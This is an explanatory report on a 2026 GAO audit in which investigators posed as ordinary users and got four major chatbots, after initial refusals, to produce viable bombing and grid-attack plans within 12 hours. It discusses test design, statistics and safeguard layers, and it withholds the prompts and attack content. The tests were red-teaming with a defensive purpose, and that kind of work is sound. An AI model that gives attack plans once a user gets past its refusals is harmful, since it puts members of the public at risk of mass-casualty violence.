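# How GAO Covertly Tested Four AI Chatbots for Help with Attack Planning in 2026

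## What GAO was asked to do, and the report's scope and dates

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of four AI chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Without telling the companies that make them, the investigators tried to get each chatbot to produce a plan for an attack in the United States. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each had produced a plan that GAO judged a person could probably carry out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO's report to Senator Maggie Hassan, describes the work. GAO completed the report in October 2026 and released it to the public the following month.

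The four chatbots GAO tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Each is a platform, meaning a public chatbot service that combines an AI model, the trained program that writes the answers, with the protections the company has put around it. Users type prompts, which are questions or instructions, and can refine an answer with further prompts. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as refusing a request, removing an answer or suspending an account. Bypassing a safeguard, often called jailbreaking, means getting an answer that the safeguard was meant to prevent. The tests were covert, in that the investigators hid who they were and the companies did not know a test was under way. GAO called the plans it obtained "viable", meaning that a person could likely carry them out with the information provided, though the attacks would not necessarily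 succeed.

### GAO and its usual work

GAO, founded in 1921, is a nonpartisan agency in the legislative branch, so it answers to Congress and not to the president. Typically a committee leader asks it to examine how a federal agency spends money or runs a program, and GAO sends back a report, often with recommendations that the agency is expected to answer.

Much of its recent work on AI follows that pattern. In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how federal agencies buy AI, after their use of it had reportedly more than doubled in a year. GAO urged agencies to collect lessons from earlier purchases and apply them to later ones. In another review, which HSToday covered in *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*, GAO convened a panel of privacy experts and found that government-wide guidance from the Office of Management and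 Budget did not fully address the main risks. It recommended that the office give agencies more direction. Both reviews concerned AI, but GAO was auditing part of the government and could address its recommendations to someone in the government.

Reviews of this kind depend on records that agencies do not always provide. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported on a review of the access that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had to systems at six agencies. GAO could not establish how far that access went or whether staff had followed the security rules. Two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

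Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said in an interview that the chatbot tests were something of a departure from the agency's usual reviews of government functions, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO was examining private companies' products rather than an agency's conduct, and it cannot order a company to change its product. Because anyone can use these platforms, investigators could run the tests without the companies' records or cooperation. Outside testers can see a platform's responses but learn little about the reasons for them, so GAO also interviewed officials from all four companies.

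In December 2025, the month the audit began, GAO published a short paper on the malicious use of generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. GAO wrote that developers had more incentive to improve performance than to address security problems such as malicious use, and that they would need to keep watching for vulnerabilities and fixing them. One of its questions for policymakers was how far generative AI systems follow existing guidance. United Nations bodies and the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point had also studied terrorist uses of AI, according to FedScoop. In 2026, GAO added its own test of the platforms that most people use.

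### The request and the objective

Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, made the request as ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy and includes members of both chambers of Congress. She was already looking into other misuses of AI. On April 16, 2026, at about the time of GAO's tests, she pressed four companies that sell voice-cloning services to do more against scammers, according to the committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), which also cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025. Her request to GAO is separate from a March 2026 House request for a GAO review of AI and terrorism.

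The report's single objective was to describe how people can use commercially available AI for malicious purposes, in ways that worsen national security risks and cause economic harm. GAO chose a mass-casualty bombing to represent the national security risk and an attack on the electrical grid to represent economic harm, and tested each scenario on two platforms. The committee's field may explain why the study gives economic harm equal weight with national security, though most of the press covered it as a study of terrorism.

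In the report's opening pages, GAO says that generative AI lets malicious actors work faster and more efficiently, and gives less skilled people detailed technical knowledge that they lack. It cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, which counts abuse and misuse by humans among the risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. These are premises of the study rather than findings. The tests bear fairly directly on speed, since GAO timed them, but less directly on skill, because the testers were investigators. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

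GAO ran the study as a performance audit, which is a review of how something works rather than an audit of accounts. In many such audits, staff compare what they find with a standard, such as a law or official guidance, ask why the two differ, and recommend how to bring them into line. GAO didn't need to do that here because its objective was to "describe". It only had to find out whether these platforms would produce such plans and report what happened. Because the objective also used the word "can", one success on one platform would be enough to show that it was possible.

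GAO made no recommendations to the companies or to any part of the government, and it did not propose a law. After the findings, the report gives a page of concluding observations and GAO's reply to the companies, but no remedy. It is up to Congress to choose one. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new year. She intends one of her first hearings there to deal with AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Her view that Congress must act is her own conclusion from GAO's findings.

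GAO also did not rank the platforms. It tested each one once, two with the bombing scenario and two with the grid scenario, so a difference between two results could come from the scenario, the investigators' luck or the platform itself. The study therefore can't show which chatbot is safest, and GAO does not claim that it does. GAO also withheld the platforms' names and labeled them A to D.

GAO also does not estimate how often such misuse occurs. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried unsuccessfully to build missiles with one company's model. GAO's tests cannot show how common such cases are, because the investigators set out to get a plan and kept going after the platforms refused. It would take data on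 actual users to determine how many people with bad intentions would try the same thing and how many of them would stop at the first refusal.

One line in GAO's conclusions goes beyond the stated objective. Mascaro quotes GAO as writing that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to national and economic security". The four tests, all from a single spring, can't show that the risk is growing because there was no earlier round to compare them with. The claim may well be right, and GAO notes elsewhere that generative AI products keep spreading.

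### What the report contains and what GAO withheld

The full title is *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, and its number is GAO-27-108814. The 27 stands for federal fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The 61-page report opens with a letter to Hassan, followed by about eleven pages of background on AI capabilities, how users interact with platforms, and how attacks on AI models work. The findings, on pages 16 to 30, cover the four platforms separately, with tables of what each one supplied. After a page of concluding observations, GAO gives four pages to the companies' views and its own evaluation of them. This section is headed "Third Party Views" and appears where a report on a federal agency would normally have agency comments.

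The report's appendices begin with five pages on objective, scope and methodology. Letters from the four companies replying to the findings come next, with six pages from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Google and one from SpaceXAI.

GAO withheld its investigators' prompts, the specific instructions the platforms gave (which Walsh called "recipes"), and the name of the platform that produced each plan. FedScoop reports that Walsh gave safety as the reason, and ABC News writes that GAO redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse of its work. Publishing the successful prompts and the instructions would show readers how to bypass safeguards and carry out an attack. Naming the platforms could also steer malicious readers toward the one that had produced the kind of plan they wanted, although GAO gave only safety as a general reason.

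GAO filtered the illustrations too. It re-created one platform's timeline with redactions, modified another platform's image, and replaced a third platform's map with a simulation. Readers can therefore use the illustrations to judge how detailed the output was, but not to check the output itself.

Because of that caution, outside researchers cannot repeat the tests. Without the prompts, they also cannot tell how much of a plan came from the platform and how much from a well-informed investigator asking leading questions. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News, but Anthropic wrote in its letter that it could not verify them. Everyone else has to rely largely on GAO's reputation and its account of its methods when judging the results.

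### The dates

News stories and GAO's own documents give several easily confused dates for this work. The tests took up only part of a longer audit, and the report became public more than a month after the date on it.

| Event | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GAO conducts the audit | December 2025 to October 2026 | Mascaro |
| Date of the usage ranking behind the choice of platforms | April 2026 | GAO |
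| GAO assigns platforms to scenarios at random | April 2026 | ABC News |
| Investigators run the tests | Spring 2026 | GAO |
| GAO dates the report and its letter to Hassan | October 16, 2026 | GAO |
| GAO releases the report to the public | November 18, 2026 | GAO's web page for *Artificial Intelligence* |

The two April entries come from different sources. In its summary, GAO writes that it used usage statistics to identify the four most-used platforms "as of April 2026" and then randomly assigned each one to a scenario and a letter. That wording dates the ranking but leaves open whether the assignment took place in the same month. ABC News reports that the assignment took place in April. The two accounts are consistent, and April is a likely date for both steps.

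The ranking also helps to date the tests. If GAO picked the platforms from April figures, its investigators can hardly have begun testing the chosen four before April, which would put the tests in late spring. The audit would have been running for about four months by then. GAO spent part of the audit consulting experts on which scenarios to use, and after the tests it still had to check the plans, interview the companies and collect their letters. The whole audit took about ten months, and the 12 hours cited in most headlines is only the upper limit on how long each platform took to generate a plan.

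GAO usually lets the member of Congress who requested a report hold it back for up to 30 days, which probably accounts for most of the 33-day wait between October 16 and November 18. On the day of the release, GAO also published a twelve-minute interview with Walsh, and Hassan held a conference call with reporters. Stories about GAO's "October report" and its "November report" refer to the same document.

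The date of the tests matters most for anyone applying the findings to the chatbots now in use. By November 18 the results were at least about five months old, and companies revise their platforms far more often than every five months. According to FedScoop, all four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.

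## Choosing the platforms and the attack scenarios

### The four most-used platforms

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GAO picked the platforms using an April 2026 survey and web-traffic data on US usage. Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, doesn't say who ran the survey or supplied the traffic data.

Survey and web-traffic data have different gaps. Survey respondents can report what they use at work or on a phone, but they may misremember. Web-traffic figures count visits to a site, so they miss people who use only the app or who reach a model through another company's software. A platform that ranks high on both is very likely popular. The order of the top four hardly matters because GAO tested all of them, but another measure might have put a different platform in fourth place. In its summary, GAO calls the group both "the four most-used"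 platforms and "four of the most used", and the second, looser wording is safer.

Because GAO followed a ranking, it could not pick platforms it expected to fail, and it tested products a would-be attacker might already have on a phone. Congress would have learned little about the products most Americans use if GAO had sought out the weakest chatbot on the market and obtained a plan from it.

Someone who wants an attack plan can try any chatbot, popular or not. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a March 2026 investigation in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harm, posed as 13-year-olds and tested ten widely used chatbots. Eight helped them plan violence. Perplexity and Meta AI, which GAO did not test, helped in almost every exchange. The ten also included Character.AI, Replika and, according to Security Management's *For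 Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, put hundreds of prompts to more than 130 AI systems, imitating people who were organizing terrorist activities, and that 60% of the systems failed. All four platforms failed GAO's test, but that doesn't show that popular platforms are weaker than average. GAO's investigators kept working on each platform after it had refused them, which makes a test harder to pass than if the tester moves on.

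The largest omission is models that users download and run on their own computers. Developers of these "open-weight" models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can use the model without an account. Counts of visits to a chatbot's website would not include that use. Several of the safeguards GAO encountered, such as suspending an account or removing an answer, work only because a company runs the service. A person who runs a model at home has no account to suspend and can also retrain the model to refuse less. GAO's findings therefore apply to company-run platforms, and any improvements the four companies have made since the spring would not affect downloaded models.

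Since June 2026, the White House has been developing a separate, voluntary program in which the government could test companies' most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials told the companies that this testing would also exclude open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, which relays a Reuters report. The White House excluded these models deliberately, whereas GAO left them out as a result of selecting platforms by popularity.

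### The two scenarios

In discussions with experts, GAO chose one scenario for each harm in its objective. The national security scenario was a mass-casualty bombing with an improvised explosive device (IED), or homemade bomb, and the economic harm scenario was an attack on the electrical grid.

The harms overlap more than this pairing suggests. A bombing in a large city would also close businesses and keep visitors away, and an attack on the grid would concern national security officials at least as much as economists. GAO's scenarios are best read as one example of each harm.

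GAO specified the type of weapon but not the target in the bombing scenario, and the type of target but not the weapon in the grid scenario. The two platforms tested on the grid scenario proposed different methods of attack, so those two tests were less alike than the two bombing tests.

Many other scenarios would have fit the objective. Fraud causes economic harm, and Hassan was already pressing companies about AI voice-cloning scams. Hacking and biological weapons bear on national security. GAO's tests don't show whether a platform that helped with an attack on the grid would have refused to help with one of those topics, or helped sooner.

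CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate based their scenarios on real attacks in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings and knife attacks, according to Security Management. A knife attack takes little technical knowledge, so a chatbot's technical help matters less there than in building a bomb or damaging the grid, which take knowledge that most people lack. GAO's choice of scenarios therefore fits its premise that generative AI can fill gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people.

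It is also practical for an auditor. Specialists in bombs or electricity supply can judge whether a plan in their field makes sense, and Brinsa reports that GAO later consulted a bomb squad commander and an official at an association of electric companies. GAO's investigators could also check a good deal without building or attacking anything.

### Assigning platforms to scenarios at random

Random assignment could split the four platforms between the two scenarios, two to each, in six ways. ChatGPT could share either the bombing or the grid scenario with any one of Claude, Gemini or Grok, leaving the other scenario to the remaining two platforms.

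If all six splits were equally likely, each platform had an even chance of facing either scenario. Any two platforms a reader might want to compare, such as Claude and Gemini, would face the same scenario in only two of the six splits, one where both get the bombing and one where both get the grid. The odds were therefore two to one that GAO would test them on different attacks.

Random assignment kept staff expectations from influencing which platforms were tested on which scenario. An investigator who thought one platform had weak safeguards on explosives, for example, could not steer it toward the bombing scenario. In a medical trial with a thousand patients, random assignment also produces two groups with similar ages and health, so a difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment. Groups of two platforms are far too small for chance to even out their differences in this way.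 If two of the four platforms had much stricter safeguards than the others, there was a one-in-three chance that both would be assigned to the same scenario, which would then look harder than it was.

GAO also assigned the letters at random, with A and B going to the platforms in the bombing scenario and C and D to those in the grid scenario. Each of the six splits allows two orders for the bombing pair and two for the grid pair, so the company names can be matched to the letters in 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. GAO has not published which of the 24 is correct.

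### Why the results cannot rank the platforms

All four platforms produced a viable plan, so they can't be ranked on GAO's main question. Gaps in the test design limit comparisons of how detailed the plans were, how long they took or how often the platforms refused. These gaps are easy to see when the tests are set out in a grid.

| Platform | Bombing scenario | Grid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A | One test | No test |
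| B | One test | No test |
| C | No test | One test |
| D | No test | One test |

Take the hours that a platform needed to produce a plan. As a simplification, treat that number as the sum of three parts, one due to the platform, one due to the scenario and one due to the way the particular conversation went. The difference between Platform A and Platform C is then:

(A's hours − C's hours) = (platform A − platform C) + (bombing − grid) + (conversation A − conversation C)

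The tests measure only the total on the left. If A took longer than C, A's safeguards may be better. It is also possible that C's company trained its model harder against bomb-making than against attacks on the grid, in which case C might have taken just as long as A on the bombing scenario. The investigators may also have found the right wording sooner in one conversation than in the other. GAO's four results are compatible with all of these explanations.

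In the bombing scenario, platforms A and B both suggested an exact date and time for the attack. In the grid scenario, one platform suggested a season and the other gave no timing. This difference is more likely due to the scenarios than to weaker safeguards on A and B, because a plan for mass casualties depends on when crowds gather, while the grid runs all year.

Comparing Platform A with B, or C with D, holds the scenario constant, but differences between individual conversations can still affect the result. ABC News reports that investigators ran the experiment once per platform, so there is no second conversation with Platform A to show how much its results vary between attempts. Without knowing that variation, nobody can tell whether a gap between A and B is large or small by comparison. Even a sound comparison within each pair wouldn't show whether A ranks above or below C.

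A crossed design tests every platform on both scenarios, which fills all eight cells of the table and takes eight tests instead of four. Each platform's average then includes one bombing test and one grid test, so the scenarios' effect is the same for every platform and cancels out when the averages are compared. Eight tests would still be too few for a trustworthy ranking. A platform might do well on explosives and badly on the grid, and with one test per cell, there would be no way to tell whether that pattern was real or luck. Running every test twice, for a total of sixteen, would begin to separate the two.

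More tests would have had drawbacks too. GAO would have had perhaps eight or sixteen attack plans to check and keep secret instead of four. Its investigators would also have become more skilled with practice, so the platforms they tested last would have faced a harder test unless GAO had varied the order. GAO didn't need the extra tests for a purely descriptive study.

The study by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate was better suited to ranking chatbots. It had more than 700 responses from ten chatbots, an average of about 70 each, so IBTimes UK could report which ones failed most often. But its researchers measured how often a chatbot helps, and one that rarely helps may still give a persistent user a complete plan.

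The test design can't support a comparison of the four platforms, though GAO's summary table encourages one by listing them side by side. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models in its response to GAO, according to FedScoop. Brinsa, who is much more critical of the companies, also writes that nobody can use the results to rank the brands or to guess how a platform would have handled the other scenario.

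### What the anonymous labels protect and what they cost

Every company's failure is public, so the letters hide only which scenario each platform faced and the details of how it behaved.

The letters keep malicious readers from picking out the platform that suits their plans. They also protect the companies from unfair comparisons, a benefit that GAO may not have intended. If the table had named the platforms, journalists and competitors would almost certainly have used it to rank them, and the company whose platform gave the most detailed plan might have lost customers because of the scenario it happened to get.

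Withholding the names hurts people with legitimate reasons to want them. A school district or business choosing a chatbot learns that all four failed, but not which kind of attack each one failed on. It can't ask its supplier whether the company has fixed the weakness GAO found. Readers of the report also can't match a company's explanation to the test it is meant to explain, because the companies' letters appear under their names while the findings are labeled with letters of the alphabet.

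Anonymity also weakens the pressure on companies to improve. Without names, the public can't credit a company if its platform resisted for much longer than the others, and a company whose platform gave way almost at once would share the blame equally with its three rivals. This objection is stronger the more the results reflect real differences between the platforms, but readers can't determine that from four tests.

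Outside researchers mainly lose the ability to check whether the companies' later changes worked. They would need to give the same scenario to the same platform, and the published report does not show which scenario GAO used on each one. They could test all four platforms on both scenarios, but they would still have no earlier result for any named platform to compare with. If GAO repeated its own tests in a later year, readers could not tell whether any one platform had become safer unless GAO kept the same letters for the same platforms.

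## How investigators posed as ordinary users and ran the tests

### Earlier tests with invented applicants

GAO used covert testing long before it tested chatbots. Its investigators typically invent a person or business, apply for something that person or business isn't entitled to, and record whether anyone stops them. The method is useful for testing controls that seem sound as written, because staff tend to follow procedures more carefully when they know an auditor is watching.

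In a recent example, GAO tested the federal government's online marketplace for health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act, the government pays part of the monthly premium for many people who buy coverage there. In October 2024, GAO applied on behalf of four people who did not exist, and the marketplace approved subsidized coverage for all four. GAO then invented 20 applicants for 2025. Eighteen of them still had coverage in September 2025, which cost the government more than $10,000 a month. GAO published these preliminary results in December 2025.

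GAO had run much the same test in 2014, the first year of health insurance marketplace coverage. Its investigators applied online or by phone under 12 invented identities and got subsidized coverage for 11 of them.

GAO called the results of both rounds illustrative and said they could not be generalized to everyone who applies or enrolls. The tests showed that someone could get past particular checks. Because GAO designed its applicants to probe those checks and did not draw them from real applications, 18 successes out of 20 does not mean that 90% of fraudulent applications succeed.

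GAO's chatbot tests follow the same reasoning, but the results are harder to interpret. The marketplace either approves an application or doesn't, while a chatbot can give hundreds of answers, some useful and some not, and an investigator has to decide when they amount to a plan. A user can also rephrase a refused request within seconds and try again, as often as the account allows.

### The accounts

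The chatbot tests took place in May, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays a report by the news channel MS NOW.

Brinsa describes the procedure, drawing on GAO's report, and has little reason to slant a detail such as which accounts the investigators opened.

GAO's investigators used individual subscriber accounts, so they tested the products as most people use them. AI companies also sell accounts to businesses for their staff, and sell software developers access through an application programming interface (API), which connects a program directly to the model. Protections can differ between these types of access, so investigators using an API might have missed safeguards that the public encounters, or encountered different ones.

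Each account belonged to an invented persona. According to Brinsa, GAO built the personas to look like ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Company staff might have guessed that a test was under way if they had noticed an account with a government email address or the name of a known safety researcher. The personas also kept the companies from treating the investigators as trusted professionals with a good reason to ask about explosives or substations.

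The investigators started with the free versions and later bought the consumer subscriptions Claude Pro, Google AI Pro (for Gemini) and SuperGrok to get higher usage limits. Free accounts generally limit the number of prompts in a given period, and someone who keeps rewording requests after refusals can reach that limit quickly. Brinsa's list of subscriptions does not include a paid ChatGPT plan.

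In its reply to GAO, Raw Story reports, SpaceXAI objected that the investigators had used a paid US account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. GAO's result for Grok may therefore not hold for free accounts or for accounts in other countries. A company may have sensible grounds for treating paying customers differently, since a payment card makes a user easier to trace. But the reply also suggests that a would-be attacker who buys a subscription gets the same treatment, and if moderation is looser for paying users, the price is a small obstacle to someone planning a bombing.

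GAO's investigators used free accounts first, then paid ones. Separate results for each stage could have shown how much the upgrade mattered. Brinsa does not say whether the decisive answers came before or after the investigators paid, so readers can't tell whether someone who never paid would have gotten as far on those three platforms.

### Prewritten prompts and improvised ones

The investigators began each test with prompts written in advance. They drew these from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), academic studies, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies and catalogs the methods attackers use against computer systems. Researchers publish test prompts so that others can put the same questions to several chatbots and compare the answers.

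The prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms. Coverage of the report focuses far less on this result than on the plans that came later, but it counts in the companies' favor. Someone who copied the same prompts from public documents that spring and gave up when they failed would have gotten no help.

Published prompts also become less useful with age, because companies can train their models to refuse them. A chatbot that refuses every published prompt may therefore have strong safeguards in general, or safeguards that work especially well on those prompts. GAO needed a second stage to distinguish between these possibilities.

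In that stage, the investigators improvised follow-up prompts based on each platform's answers and got the information they were after. GAO says it used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" but does not publish them.

Common techniques worked even though prompts from public sources had failed in the first stage, probably because a technique is more general than a prompt. A company can teach a model to refuse a particular request and close variants of it without blocking the general approach behind them. It is harder to prepare for an investigator who applies a known approach in new wording and adjusts it after every answer.

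Improvising made the tests more realistic, since a real attacker would also react to refusals. It also made the platforms harder to compare, because each conversation developed differently. GAO's first stage was more standardized, and all four platforms did equally well in it.

The investigators seem to have asked many follow-up questions on at least one platform. According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh said in an interview GAO published with its report that the agency had submitted more than 300 prompts to one of the companies. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, and the two figures may well describe the same conversations.

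### The stopping rule

GAO decided in advance when each test would end. According to Brinsa, investigators were to stop as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours (three eight-hour days) if it had not.

The 24-hour limit made it possible for a platform to pass. Without it, the testers could have kept going for weeks until they succeeded. If a platform had held out for 24 hours, GAO would have had to report that. This result would not have proved the platform safe against someone with a month to spare, but readers would have known how much testing it had withstood.

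Three working days is still a generous allowance for the tester. Suppose an investigator has a one-in-ten chance of getting usable information in any given hour, and that failing in one hour doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of success within *n* hours is then:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That comes to 10% after one hour, 72% after 12 hours and 92% after 24. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and real hours are not independent, because investigators learn from refusals and a company may suspend the account. But the arithmetic shows how safeguards that hold most of the time can still fail a test like GAO's.

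The rule also used a lower standard than the one GAO applied in its findings. Investigators judged whether a plan was "potentially feasible" during the conversation, but GAO called a plan viable only after further research and consulting experts. Having a bomb squad commander assess every answer as it came in would have been impractical. GAO judged all four plans viable, so it did not have to decide whether to reopen a test because later checks had shown a plan to be worthless.

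Because the investigators stopped at the first success, they did not test how much more detail a platform would supply, or whether it would produce a second plan more readily than the first. This limited the amount of dangerous material that GAO had to store and protect, but the plans therefore do not show the most that the platforms would have provided.

### The 12-hour figure

GAO writes that each platform took "less than 12 hours to generate the attack plans", which is less than half of the 24 allowed. Since the limit was in working hours, the 12 hours are probably working hours too, which would make them a day and a half at the office.

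A chatbot usually answers within seconds or minutes, so the investigators must have spent most of that time reading answers, thinking about them and writing the next prompt. OpenAI counted 325 responses. If they all came within the 12 hours, the investigators received one about every two minutes and 13 seconds on average, or more often if the test was shorter.

The figure excludes the work done before and after the conversations. An attacker would not need to do everything an auditor does, but would still have to choose an aim beforehand, and afterward obtain what the plan required and carry it out.

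GAO's 12-hour limit applied to each platform separately, so the four tests together could have taken up to 48 hours. Some news coverage makes the limit sound like a total. Raw Story, for example, writes that investigators had two bombing plans and two plans against the grid within 12 hours.

The 12-hour figure is an upper limit, not an average. For example, tests that took 2, 3, 4 and 11 hours would average 5 hours, while tests that took 10, 11, 11 and 11.5 hours would average almost 11, and "less than 12 hours" would be true of both sets. A reader who takes 12 hours as typical will probably overestimate how long the tests took, and can't tell by how much.

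GAO cautions that the time needed "could vary for many reasons, including the topic and user experience". The topic matters because companies may guard some subjects more firmly than others, and because some plans require more pieces of information.

The user's experience could matter even more. Someone who has used chatbots a great deal will recognize an evasive answer and know when a line of questions is leading nowhere, and someone who knows the subject will notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. A beginner may do neither, and may also be slower. At five minutes per prompt, 325 prompts would take about 27 hours, which is longer than GAO's own limit. However, a user who already had a working bypass might finish in minutes.

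FedScoop quotes Hassan as saying on the day of the release that a terrorist can log onto a platform and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO's investigators did get plans in that time, but whether a given terrorist could depends on how that person's skill compares with theirs, which GAO did not measure.

GAO's web page for the report says that the information was not new but that the platforms combined it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO did not have a second team try to produce the same plans with a search engine and a library, an omission the companies raised in their replies. Weeks or months may be a fair estimate, but unlike the 12 hours, GAO did not measure it.

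### How ordinary the users were

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, writes that the investigators posed "as would-be attackers", while Brinsa writes that their personas were made to look like ordinary people. On its page for the Walsh interview, GAO says only that it "went undercover", which fits both descriptions.

Brinsa's wording is the better guide to the personas because it comes from a description of how GAO set up the accounts, while Lichtenberg's phrase comes from a one-sentence summary at the top of a news story. The two can also be reconciled, since the investigators posed as ordinary people but sought the kind of information an attacker would want.

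It is less clear how well the investigators represented ordinary users. A persona can change what a company sees, such as the account's name and type and perhaps the writing style, but not what the investigator knows. A person with limited knowledge of AI would be unlikely to start by looking up test prompts from NIST, MITRE and academic journals, and might not know those prompts existed.

The investigators also had reasons to continue that most users lack. Getting past the refusals was their job, and they had up to three paid working days to do it. They could consult colleagues and had nothing to fear from the police, whereas someone who really wanted to build a bomb might worry, after the first few refusals, that the company would report the account. Anthropic's reply to GAO, which Mascaro quotes, refers to what "a determined tester" can achieve, and that description seems accurate for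 anyone who sends hundreds of prompts.

Other parts of the design bring the tests closer to what an untrained person could do. Anyone can open the accounts, the subscriptions were ordinary consumer ones, and GAO describes the techniques as common. GAO also asked outside specialists to judge the plans, which suggests that the people typing the prompts were not experts in explosives or electricity supply, although GAO would have wanted independent opinions in any case. If the testers were not experts, the platforms probably supplied much of the technical content.

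The tests represent ordinary users' accounts much better than their skill at getting around refusals. This is less of a weakness for GAO's purpose because the average user does not want to plan an attack. The few who do may be as persistent as GAO's investigators, since they have a strong motive and no 24-hour limit. FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion, which begins "Had we been malicious actors" and so compares the investigators with attackers rather than the general public.

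The weak point is GAO's premise that generative AI particularly helps less skilled people. Persistence does not require training, but choosing a technique, adapting it to a refusal and recognizing a useful answer may. A direct test would recruit people with no background in AI or the subject, give each of them the same task and the same number of hours, and count how many succeed. Researchers could substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty to avoid giving volunteers a plan for a bomb, but the platforms would then have less reason to refuse. GAO's four tests had no such volunteers, so they do not show how many beginners would have got past the first refusals.

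## How the platforms' safeguards responded

### Where a company can act

The refusals GAO's investigators received are one of several layers of protection. A company can train its model to decline a request, add filters around the model to catch what the training misses, and review the accounts of people who keep asking. In its earlier paper on malicious use, GAO also distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a system from protection they add around it.

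A model learns to refuse during training, when its developer rewards it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. No developer can list every harmful request in advance, so the model has to generalize from its training examples. The model can also redirect the user to something safer, such as advice on storing household cleaners when the user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home.

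Filters are usually separate AI models, called classifiers, that label text as acceptable or unacceptable. A filter can block a prompt before the main model answers it, or withdraw an answer already shown to the user. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a filter that works in stages. An initial check picks out suspicious exchanges and passes them to a more powerful classifier, which screens both the user's prompts and the model's answers. The company's previous system screened only the answers. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less often against the new system than against any other approach it had tested.

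Account review covers what a user does over a longer period and can end in a warning, a suspension or a report to the police. It depends on monitoring, and GAO reported in October 2024 that commercial developers try to monitor their models continuously after release but recognize that the models may still be open to attack.

One case from February 2026 involved two of these layers, a refusal and an account ban. ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI also banned the user's account, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. But OpenAI notes that such users may work with several AI models, so a ban on one platform doesn't necessarily stop them.

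The reactions that GAO recorded fit these layers as follows.

| Layer | What it examines | Usual timing | Reaction in GAO's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | The user's request and the conversation so far | Before the model gives the information | Refusals on all four platforms |
| Filters | Prompts, answers or both | Within seconds | Removed content, though some removals may have been errors |
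| Account review | A user's activity over time | Minutes to days later | One suspended account |

### The order of events

GAO's results table uses a single yes or no to record whether a platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. All four platforms got a yes. A platform that only refused requests gets the same yes as one that also suspended the account, so the table doesn't show how many layers of safeguards responded on each.

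All four chatbots refused at first. Mascaro reports that in one of the bombing tests, the platform declined to give detailed information about the device, then supplied it after the investigators got around its safeguards. The other tests had similar outcomes.

Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Raw Story mentions only one deletion, of parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, and says it may have been an error. Brinsa's count is probably more reliable because it draws on GAO's report, whereas Raw Story was relaying another outlet's story. Neither describes any later action by the fourth company.

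The suspension came "after testing", but it may have followed the decisive answer by only minutes, because GAO's stopping rule ended the test at that answer. Even so, the user had already received the information. The deletions came later, and a user who had copied the text would still have it.

It is also unclear which layer of safeguards, if any, caused the deletions. A filter normally acts within seconds, so a removal the next day looks more like the result of a slower scan or an account review, unless the platform failed to store the conversation properly. GAO lists "removal of information" among the safeguards that its prompts triggered, but its summary does not separate the next-day deletions from removals during the tests. If GAO meant only the next-day deletions, and those were storage errors, its tests offer no evidence that a filter removed anything.

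Late enforcement can still help, because an attacker with a plan needs time to prepare, and a company that notices the conversation a day later could alert the police. Raw Story reports that Hassan wants to require companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Suspending a user without reporting them achieves much less, since the user already has the plan and can move to another platform.

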